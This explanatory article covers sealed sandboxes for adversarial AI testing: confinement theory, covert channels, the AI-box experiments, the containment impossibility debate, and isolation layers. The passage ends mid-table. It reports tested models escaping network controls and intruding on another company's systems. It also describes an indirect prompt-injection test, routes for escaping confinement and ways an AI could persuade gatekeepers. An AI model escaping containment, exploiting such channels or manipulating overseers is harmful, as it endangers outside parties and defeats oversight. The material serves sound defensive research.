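# Sealed symbolic sandboxes for adversarial tests of AI systems

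## What a sealed symbolic sandbox is

A sealed symbolic sandbox is an isolated environment whose builders have stated its limits in a formal notation. Inside it, an AI system can meet hostile inputs or attempt dangerous tasks without real effects. It is used for adversarial stress tests, which use hostile inputs, hard tasks or reduced safeguards to find out how an AI system fails or the most it can do. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack shows little of its skill at cyberattacks, so evaluators measuring that skill turn the refusals down or off. The test is then safe only if the environment contains the model. In July 2026, the AI developer OpenAI was testing several models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" when, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet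 and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests of its Claude models that also deliberately ran without cyber safeguards, in an environment that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet.

"Sealed symbolic sandbox" is a descriptive phrase with no standard definition. Its three words come from different traditions and imply different requirements, so it helps to define each one separately.

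In computer security, a sandbox is an environment for running an untrusted program or AI system that limits what it can read, change or contact. In the usual sense, given in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the program has a limited view of the computer and can use only the resources that someone has explicitly allowed. For AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, the limits include a restricted view of the files, bounded network access and no passwords or keys unless the operator grants them. The sandbox's boundary separates what the tested system may reach from everything else, and includes the mechanisms that enforce this separation. One common mechanism is the container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host computer's kernel (the core of the operating system). Another is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own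 kernel. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* gives the separate kernel as the main difference between its microVMs for coding agents and ordinary containers.

A sealed sandbox has no route, direct or indirect, by which the tested system can affect or contact anything outside a permitted set. Many sandboxes are not sealed because they have openings by design, for example so that a coding agent can download software packages. A direct route is egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. An indirect route might be a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant for communication, such as the time a computation takes. The permitted set is never empty, since a test that let no result out would be useless. A claim that a sandbox is sealed therefore means little without a list of what may cross its boundary.

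"Symbolic" means that the states, actions and rules are written in a formal notation, so that people or programs can check claims about them. A simple version is a configuration file. On the evaluation platform of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the operator of a test lists the internet hosts that the sandbox may reach. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, at the stricter of its two settings the platform compares that list with the task's requirements, and does not start a task that requires network access if the operator has allowed none. A more ambitious version is a mathematical model of the whole system with a proof about it, typically of noninterference, the property that nothing one party does changes what another party can observe.

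Either way there is a specification gap, the difference between the real system and the formal description about which someone proves or checks something. A simple configuration mistake can create one. Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute, by default writes a configuration that gives containers no network. But a custom configuration replaces that default entirely, according to the institute's *Sandboxing*, and the container software's own default is a network with outbound internet access. An evaluator who writes a custom configuration and forgets the line that disables the network therefore gives the containers internet access, and may still believe they have none.

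### Three things that go by the name

People use "sandbox" for at least three arrangements, which differ in what they can prevent.

With an enforced boundary, the agent runs real commands on a real operating system, and a mechanism outside its control blocks anything that isn't permitted. As long as the mechanism works, it does so regardless of what the model believes or is trying to do. It doesn't control what the agent does inside the boundary, so the agent can still delete every file in its own container or cheat on its task. As METR's documentation puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does."

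In an emulated environment, the tools and websites are imitations, so actions taken through them change only a simulated state. For example, an agent that books a flight adds a row to a test database without contacting an airline. Emulation does not restrain the agent's other tools. If the agent can also run commands on the evaluators' computer, those commands need their own enforced boundary. An unconvincing imitation may also lead to test awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently from how it would in use.

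A prompt-only boundary is a statement in the model's instructions, for example that it is in a simulation and has no internet access. The statement can change what the model attempts, but it cannot block any action. In Anthropic's account of 30 July 2026, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the access in place, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. A false statement like this is arguably worse than none, because it removes a reason for the model to be cautious.

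Evaluators can, and often should, combine the three so that the failure of one is not enough to cause harm. This use of several independent protections is called defence in depth. A prompt is a poor choice for one of these protections because its effect depends on the behaviour of the system under test.

### How a language model acts at all

A language model emits text. For anything else to happen, other software, called the harness, has to treat some of that text as a request and carry it out. The harness also passes tasks to the model and records the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name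 and arguments, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which runs this loop, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, stores the records and grades the results. One program can do both jobs.

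In the usual arrangement, the model runs outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, describes a deliberate separation between where the model runs and where its tool calls take effect. Inspect, the harness, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, describes the sandbox as a limit on what the agent can read, write and modify. It treats the design of the harness, which determines how much of the environment to expose, as the central choice.

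A model may have several ways to reach the outside world, and the sandbox may cover only one. Codex gives the model a written description of its sandbox, including which folders it may write to and whether it has network access. Bolin notes that this sandbox applies only to the tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits. Inspect's no-network setting likewise restricts only the processes inside the container. The harness, the model provider and any web-search tool keep whatever connections they had. METR advises its users to treat turning on any tool that runs on a model provider's servers as granting network access.

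The same mechanics explain why a model that only answers in text needs much less containment. Anthropic describes the simplest evaluation as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. Without tools, nothing in this process turns text into action, and evaluators mainly have to be careful about who reads any hazardous answers. But if the grader runs code from the model's answer, it needs a sandbox, and Inspect's documentation lists such graders among the reasons for having one. A human reader can also act on what a model writes, which is an old worry in the debate over confinement.

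An agent with a shell, by contrast, can run any program on the machine, write new ones and open whatever connections the system permits. The UK AI Security Institute sorts the necessary limits along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can break out onto the machine that runs the sandbox) and network (which outside systems it can contact).

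### A program-repair test from input to grade

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a coding agent will obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in its files. They write a tiny program that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. They add a notes file and a decoy file containing a made-up password. In the notes, they include an instruction for any AI assistant to send the decoy file to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, a hostile instruction that reaches the model through data rather than through the user.

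The harness starts a new container from a stored image and copies the three files into it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes creating a new container for each run and destroying it afterwards as the most common approach. The container is limited to half a gigabyte of memory and has no network access. The harness then sends the model a description of a single shell tool and the task of making the program return zero for an empty list.

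The model generates requests to list the files, then to read the program, then to read the notes. For each request, the harness sends a command across the boundary into the container and returns the output. When it returns the notes, the hostile line enters the model's prompt. The sandbox lets the line through by design, because the evaluators want to see what the model does next.

If the model ignores the line, it continues the repair. If it obeys, it emits a tool call that would send the decoy file out of the container. The harness passes the command on, but it fails because the container has no network, and the model receives the error message. The file has not left the container, and the record of the run includes the attempt. If the evaluators had also given the model a web tool that ran on the provider's servers, the container's network setting would not have applied to that tool.

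The model edits the program and sends a closing message, which is weak evidence that the repair worked because an agent can report a success that never happened. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript, the full record of the run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. To grade the outcome, the harness copies the evaluators' tests into the container and runs them. The repair passes if the test that used to fail now succeeds and no other test breaks. Anthropic describes this rule for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. A second grader searches the transcript for any attempt to send the decoy. The two results stay separate because an agent can pass the repair and fail the security check.

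A single run is weak evidence because a model's output varies between runs. If the agent resists the planted line in 75% of runs, the chance that it resists three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that every try succeeds when users need consistency. This suits security better than measuring the share of tasks solved at least once in several tries, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

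The example has four boundaries. The first is between the model and the harness. Only text crosses it, and the tool list determines which actions that text can trigger. The second is between the harness and the container, where commands go in and output comes out. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an agent might in future use this output to attack the harness. The third, between the container and the host, is the kernel they share, or a separate kernel in a microVM. The fourth is between the container and the network, which are not connected in this configuration.

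### The definition as a tuple

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer the most explicit definition so far. They wrote it with robots and industrial systems chiefly in mind, but it covers purely digital agents too. For them an AI sandbox is a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. They write it as

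*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*).

| Letter | Component | In the program-repair test |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | The system under test | The model together with the loop that lets it act |
| *E* | The environment | The container's operating system, the program, the notes and the decoy |
| *B* | The boundary | The single shell tool, the separation from the host, the missing network |
| *C* | The scenarios that evaluators can control | The choice of bug, and the wording and place of the planted line |
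| *M* | Measurement | The program tests and the search of the transcript |
| *I* | Intervention | A time limit, a command that stops the run, a reset to a fresh container |
| *A* | Evidence artifacts | The transcript, the configuration, the image version, the test results |
| *R* | Residual risk | An unknown flaw in the shared kernel, for instance |

The definition excludes any environment without a meaningful boundary or a way to produce evidence. An environment bounded only by a prompt is not a sandbox, because its *B* is empty. Neither is a well-locked container that keeps no records, because it has no *A*.

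The letters also discipline what evaluators may conclude. Singh and colleagues separate the property that a test observed from the claim about deployment that someone wants to draw from it. They grade each kind of evidence that the claim needs as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and let the lowest grade cap the whole:

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over every *d* in Rel(*D*),

where *D* is the deployment claim, Rel(*D*) the set of evidence dimensions it cannot do without, and *e*(*d*) the grade of each. One of their cases concerns agents that do well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, a set of tools with a simulated state. The records can be excellent and the runs repeatable. Yet nothing in them shows that permission controls would contain an agent with real accounts, so the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts gets the grade Absent. The narrower claim,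 that it completes tasks with the sandboxed tools, survives.

In the repair test, a thousand runs with the same planted line would give a precise figure for that line but leave the evidence about other attacks Weak. The claim "This agent is safe to use on a company's code" could then be rated no higher than Weak. Singh and colleagues stress that the rule is a policy for limiting inferences and does not give a probability of safety. The rule also depends on someone choosing Rel(*D*) honestly, because leaving out a dimension with weak evidence raises the grade.

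Singh and colleagues identify two ways an attack can defeat a sandbox. It can breach containment and cause harm outside, or it can corrupt the evidence by changing the environment, scenarios, measurements or records so that a claim looks better supported than it is. In the repair exercise, an agent that rewrote the tests would harm nobody outside the container but would still earn a false pass, so the harness keeps the evaluators' tests out of the container until the agent has finished.

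## Confinement theory and the debate over boxed AI, 1973 to 2021

The theory of sealed sandboxes began with a problem about rented software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls the service, on private data. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading or changing files without permission, but it could still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the service's owner. Unlike bad work, which shows up in wrong outputs, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the problem of constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

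Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, including a hostile one, and accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement. Confinement in this sense is a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, whatever kind of program it is. Nobody has to read the code or predict its behaviour. Much of the later argument over AI depends on this point.

### Why covert channels are the hard case

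Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program. The rule is sufficient but impractical, because nearly every useful program relies on the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed calls to trusted programs, and required that any untrusted program called by a confined one be confined too. The customer has to trust the supervisor, now usually called the kernel, because it cannot be confined. The supervisor also has to block every channel through which data could escape, and Lampson sorted these channels into three classes.

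| Class | Lampson's example | Counterpart in the program-repair test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the service's owner can read | A folder that the container shares with the host |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service | The transcript and the grade |
| Covert | The service's effect on the speed of the computer | The container's load on a processor that other jobs also use |

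Storage channels are fairly easy to block once someone has found them, but some are hard to recognise as storage. For example, many systems lock a file while a program is using it. A second program can learn one bit of information, whether the file is locked, by trying to open it. The supervisor can close this channel by giving one of the two programs its own copy of the file.

A legitimate channel has to stay open because the owner must see the bill. Restricting the bill's format can cut the information it carries to a few bits or tens of bits, but cutting it to zero takes more drastic measures.

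Lampson's definition of covert channels excludes the misuse of storage, which later writers include. A program that alternates between heavy and light use of the processor changes how fast everything else runs, and another program can measure that. Random noise from other users slows the transmission but doesn't stop it, because encodings from information theory can get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero.

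Lampson saw no rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Ordinary debugging doesn't help much either, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer specify what the confined program may put into each channel and have the supervisor enforce those limits, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, because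 users can also judge time from outside the system.

Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Whether that is enough depends on what the sandbox protects. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years.

### Noninterference

If nobody can list all the channels, a definition of security that doesn't need the list would help. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied one, called noninterference. Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* explains that their method separates a model, which describes the system, from a policy, which states the security requirement. Verification then shows that the system satisfies the policy.

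The model is a machine with a set of states and a fixed starting state. Each action belongs to one of the parties using the machine and moves it from one state to the next. A history *w* is any finite sequence of actions. Let run(*w*) be the state that the machine reaches after *w*, and let view(*s*) be everything that the outside observer can see in state *s*. Finally, let purge(*w*) be the same history with all of the confined party's actions deleted and everyone else's left in order. The confined party does not interfere with the observer if

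view(run(*w*)) = view(run(purge(*w*))), for every history *w*.

Deleting everything the confined party did from any possible sequence of events must not change what the observer sees. If this holds, the observer cannot learn anything from the confined party. SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, credits it with giving a formal basis to military security policies, under which users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. In a sandbox, the confined party is the tested system and the observer is everything outside.

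An attempt to prove noninterference would expose the locked-file channel even to someone who had never thought of a lock as a channel. Suppose the confined program opens a file, and the observer then gets an error when trying to open it. In the purged history, the confined program never opened the file, so the observer's attempt succeeds. The two views differ, so noninterference fails.

But the proof covers only what the model includes. If view(*s*) includes the observer's error messages but not how long each operation took, a system can satisfy the equation and still leak information through its timing. This specification gap also limits the later machine-checked proofs about real systems.

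Testing can't replace proof here, because noninterference compares pairs of histories, and the record of a single run, however complete, doesn't show whether it holds. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a survey chapter, contrasts it with properties that only forbid undesirable behaviour. Standard methods of building a system step by step from its specification preserve those properties but tend not to preserve security. For example, a specification might leave open the order in which a program lists two files. An implementation that chose the order according to secret data would meet the specification but leak one bit.

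Strict noninterference is also too strong a requirement for a test. If evaluators can read the grade, the tested system's actions affect what they see, so the equation fails. A later variant, intransitive noninterference, permits information to flow out only through a named intermediary, such as a grading program. A proof of this property shows that no information bypasses the grader, but not what the grader itself lets through, which became the main question in the debate about AI.

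### The AI-box experiments

Lampson's customer could safely read the service's output, because the danger was a leak to somebody else. Writers on advanced AI worried that this legitimate channel was itself dangerous, because the person reading the answers is the obvious one for a system with its own aims to influence.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued with people who thought that sealed hardware and a text-only link to the programmers would contain an AI, and who could not imagine being talked into releasing it. Yudkowsky claimed that a "transhuman" intelligence could take over a human mind through a text terminal, and proposed a role-play in which one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They talk in a private channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper receives a small payment if the AI stays in. Yudkowsky played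 the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both gatekeepers released the AI. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky later played three more games and lost two.

Some of the rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game favour the AI's player, and others favour the gatekeeper. The AI's player may not offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing a particular phrase does not count as a release. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper tests a cure the AI has offered, the AI's player decides the result. Both players keep the conversation secret.

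A single release refutes the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, that no gatekeeper could be persuaded to release the AI. It is hard to conclude much more from the games. Three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, even if the players had been a random sample, which they were not. A superhuman persuader could presumably do better than a human playing the AI. But gatekeepers may also give in more readily in the games than they would in reality, because a gatekeeper who releases a fictional AI loses only a few dollars and endangers nobody. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A later player, Tuxedage, reported further wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, but also found the rules lacking in several ways and rewrote them.

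The rules also leave out some simple protections. The single gatekeeper may not consult friends or a committee, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree to a release. Most adversarial stress tests involve no release decision, because the harness destroys the container when the run ends. This narrows the problem but does not remove it, since the AI could still persuade an evaluator to do something else, such as add a tool or run a file.

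### A useful answer is itself a channel

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses Oracle AIs, which act on the world only by answering questions. The role-play assumes a system of this kind. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider an Oracle AI safer than an AI that acts freely, but still dangerous, because its users can be manipulated and may come to depend on it. They therefore examine precautions to add to the box.

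The underlying argument is that a system that gives useful answers affects the outside world through the people who act on them, since an answer is useful only if it changes what somebody does. If the system's aims influence which answers it gives, those effects may serve its aims. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's conclusion that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless".

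This seems right but leaves out how much influence a given channel allows, which depends on the design. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) assume that most Oracles would be motivated to manipulate their users through the content of their answers, and propose two designs that would remove the motive or the means.

Their counterfactual Oracle chooses each answer as if nobody will read it. The operators occasionally hide an answer from everyone, wait until the truth is known, and reward the Oracle for accuracy. They give no reward when people read the answer, so an Oracle that maximises its expected reward gains nothing by influencing readers. This works only for questions whose answers someone can check later, and only if training produces a system that pursues the reward as described. The low-bandwidth Oracle picks from a short list of answers. With *k* options,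 a reply carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a choice among eight carries at most three.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) takes the restriction further. It defines an AI confinement problem modelled on Lampson's and proposes a protocol based on "safe questions", which a human could answer without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The reply is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong reply delays the cure by three years, the same as a wrong guess would. A group of experts reviews each question beforehand, and people interact with the AI only through simple programs that cannot release it.

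The protocol limits the damage from one answer much better than the damage from many. A coin toss would delay the cure by a year and a half on average, whereas an AI that knew the truth and lied would delay it by the full three years every time. Thirty one-bit answers can together encode any of about a billion messages. The operators would need to limit the total number of answers and compare the AI's record with chance. They would also have to resist asking for slightly more informative answers once the first few had proved useful, which is probably harder. Yampolskiy doesn't expect the box to hold forever. A later essay, *The AI containment problem*, describes long-term confinement as unlikely and offers the protocol as a way to gain researchers time. It also gives a modern example of a covert channel, in which an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send signals.

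### Containers for tests

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, comes closest to the sealed sandbox because it deals with testing a boxed AI, while most of this literature deals with using one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with at least human-level ability across most tasks. The three researchers expect careful developers to test such a system before using it, and point out that the test itself may be unsafe. Many ordinary goals would give the system reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. Its container therefore has to make tests safe and reliable before anyone knows the system's abilities or goals.

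They consider an air gap (no network connection to other computers) insufficient and recommend defence in depth. They also distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), adds that the container should protect tripwires from the system under test. Tripwires are mechanisms that raise an alarm or shut the system down when it does something forbidden. A system that could reach its tripwires could disable them, so a clean record would not be evidence that it had done nothing forbidden.

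### The argument from undecidability

All of these proposals treat containment as difficult engineering. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure finishes with the correct answer for every program and input.

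They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, "and allows it otherwise". Such a strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm humans. The proof shows that this function cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and is right about every program and input.
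2. Take any program *T* with any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, carries out an explicit harmful operation called HarmHumans.
3. *T* cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it is a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* finishes on *I*.
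4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether *T* finishes on *I*.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

This proof is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input includes everything those programs could take as input, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

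The mathematics is sound and mostly old. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of it to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. The dispute is over what this implies for controlling AI. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* presented the result to the public under a title that suggests no form of control could work. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021) is more careful. Its preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), had called containment itself impossible, but the published version changed this to "total containment" and added that approximate solutions remain possible, with an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

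### What the theorem leaves open

CSER's main reply is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. An example cited by Alfonseca and colleagues has since come to support this reply. It is the busy beaver problem, the problem of finding the most that a program of a given size can write before it stops. The problem is undecidable in general, and in 2021 the answer for five-state machines was unknown, with about 40 machines unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof.

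In its reply, CSER also suggests building AI systems that do not run arbitrary programs. This suggestion no longer suits coding agents with shell access, whose users want them to write and run new programs constantly. The better replies for such agents don't depend on the program being predictable.

One of them is to let the checker reject whatever it can't clear. A checker is sound if every program it clears is harmless, and complete if it clears every harmless program. The theorem shows that no checker that always finishes can be both, but it can easily be sound if it may reject harmless programs. Such a checker clears HaltHarm when *T* obviously loops forever, but rejects it when *T* searches for a counterexample to an unsettled conjecture, even though the conjecture may be true and the program harmless. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*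 (2014), an earlier argument from the halting problem, likewise acknowledges that an algorithm may still answer correctly for some inputs and give no definite answer for others.

A deadline also deals with a worry that co-author Iyad Rahwan raises in the Max Planck release, that nobody could tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. If the checker has not cleared the program in time, the program doesn't run. The checker's errors can all be unnecessary rejections, so a small positive error rate does not have to mean missed dangers. However, a checker that rejects nearly everything is useless, even though it is safe. Soundness also requires a formal definition of harm. Nobody has one for harm to humans in general, but a narrower property, such as "opens no network connection", is much easier to define.

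The other reply, Lampson's, is that a boundary can permit a short list of actions and block the rest without any analysis of the program inside, so the harmful operation in step 2 fails whether or not *T* finishes. The proof relies on the same idea in step 3, which treats *T* as harmless, whatever it computes, because it is cut off from the outside world. By the paper's reasoning, an arbitrary program with no way to act is safe to run, and the impossibility appears only when the program has a harmful action available and the controller must permit every harmless use of that action.

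Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions of this kind for superintelligence. They argue that people would want such a machine to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that it would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable objection to keeping a deployed system in a box forever, but it is much weaker against a test, in which the agent may need only three files and half a gigabyte of memory.

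A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could determine whether any program on it halts by running the program until it stops or repeats a state. This method is impractical because even half a gigabyte of memory is about 4.3 billion bits, which allows 2 to the power of 4.3 billion states, far too many to check. CSER likewise concedes that programs can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

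The boundary reply also has a gap, which writers on Oracles identified. The reply works if the permitted list contains no harmful action, but a test has to permit at least one output. It's hard to see how a pass or a fail could do much damage. But if the output is a long transcript that an engineer reads, or a program that somebody later runs on another machine, the person who receives it may carry out the harmful operation outside the box.

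## Isolation layers for running model-written code, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, measuring how well a language model could program meant running thousands of untrusted programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's first Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions (the later coding agent has the same name). They graded it by running its answers to a benchmark of 164 problems. They generated 200 programs for each problem, or 32,800 in total, too many for anyone to read first.

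"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) gives two reasons for caution in running model-written programs. The model had learned from public code, which is written by people with unknown intentions and is sometimes malicious. The model's own programs were also often wrong, and its largest version solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. The sandbox therefore had to stop programs from changing the host or the network, leaving anything behind after the test, reading sensitive resources, or sending data out.

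Chen and colleagues judged ordinary containers too weak because software such as Docker can share the host's resources with a container, which could let a malicious container compromise the host. They chose gVisor, a system from Google that emulates those resources. gVisor protected the host but not other machines on the network, so the team added firewall rules that blocked all inbound and outbound connections except those needed to control the experiment.

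Each of those programs ran against its tests and then stopped. An agent can read an error message and try something else, hundreds of times in one run, so the same boundary now has to withstand a much wider range of actions.

### What stands between the code and the host

To read a file or open a connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has several hundred kinds of system call, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them may give a program control of the whole machine. The isolation layers differ mainly in which system calls reach the host's kernel, and by what path.

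Process restrictions are the weakest layer. The tested program remains an ordinary process on the host, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. For example, a seccomp filter lists the system calls that a process may make. Other settings remove administrator privileges or cap the number of processes. The program still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and it shares the files too unless a rule restricts access to them. These restrictions barely slow the program, but a filter that is too strict breaks it, so general-purpose filters tend to allow many calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) reports that Docker's standard filter allowed 361 system calls unconditionally in a release from May 2026.

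Containers add namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes, and control groups, which cap memory and processor time. Most software runs in a container unchanged and at close to full speed. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments*, a 2024 paper on information leaks, attributes both this efficiency and the much weaker isolation to the shared kernel. AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools for Amazon's cloud, lists attacks on the host kernel among the threats its standard container setting does not cover. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026. Many of them would be unreachable from any given container, but a single reachable one can be enough to break the isolation.

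gVisor puts a second kernel in front of the host's. This kernel is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, that imitates Linux. When the tested code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry answers. As Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* puts it, the container "never directly touches the host kernel". (Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines.) The Sentry does have to use the host kernel for some of its work, but a filter limits it to 84 kinds of system call. An attacker would usually need to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw behind one of those 84.

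*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) still ranks gVisor below a lightweight virtual machine, because the host handles some of the calls. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) reports that gVisor has high system call overheads and slower input and output. Programs also fail if they depend on parts of Linux that the Sentry lacks, and evaluators could easily mistake this for a failure by the model.

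The processor's virtualisation features separate a microVM's kernel from the host. A program called the virtual machine monitor supplies the microVM's virtual disk and network card. To escape, an attacker generally needs a flaw in the monitor or in the part of the host kernel that manages virtual machines. Amazon's Firecracker is a small monitor, with about 50,000 lines of code according to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), and it runs under process restrictions in case an attacker takes it over. MicroVMs on the same machine still share the hardware and the host kernel underneath their monitors.

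The same study says Firecracker is advertised as using less than 5 megabytes of extra memory per machine and taking 125 milliseconds to start. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) cites a comparison in which Firecracker did better than gVisor on network bandwidth, memory allocation and file access. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), by the vendor of a rival system, found Firecracker and gVisor slower than the alternatives at memory operations. These differences matter little in a test that spends most of its time waiting for the model. Firecracker's need for a host with virtualisation extensions is a bigger inconvenience, and gVisor can run without them.

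Separate hardware is the strongest layer. If the tested code has a computer to itself, it shares no processor, memory or kernel with anything that the evaluators need to protect. This also removes some of Lampson's covert channels. The 2024 paper on information leaks examined how changes in a processor's clock frequency can reveal what is running on it, and a microVM doesn't remove that problem because it shares a processor with its neighbours. The drawbacks are that each test needs its own machine, resets are slower, and evaluators must supply everything in advance if the machine is offline.

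Network limits need their own mechanism, because none of these layers controls what the code may contact. Even a dedicated computer isn't sealed if it has an ordinary internet connection. Network filters vary in what they check. Docker's microVM sandboxes force web traffic through a proxy that allows or refuses each domain, and they block every other kind of outside connection. The proxy doesn't inspect the content, so an agent can send anything to a permitted site that accepts uploads.

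### Five products compared

In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products for AI-written code, all installed on one server with default settings. Three use microVMs: E2B (built on Firecracker), arrakis (on Cloud Hypervisor) and microsandbox (on libkrun). The other two are gVisor and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers.

To measure attack surface, they counted the kinds of host system call each engine made during a small data-analysis job and checked from inside the sandbox whether 14 kernel features with a history of serious flaws were reachable. For leakage, they ran 28 checks for details of the host. For layering, they recorded which of seven standard Linux restrictions were on by default and which an operator could not add without rewriting the product. For patching, they compared each product's engine with the latest release.

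| Product | Kinds of host system call | Risky features in reach (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Restrictions on by default (of 7) | Restrictions that cannot be added | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (microVM) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted (microVM) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days |
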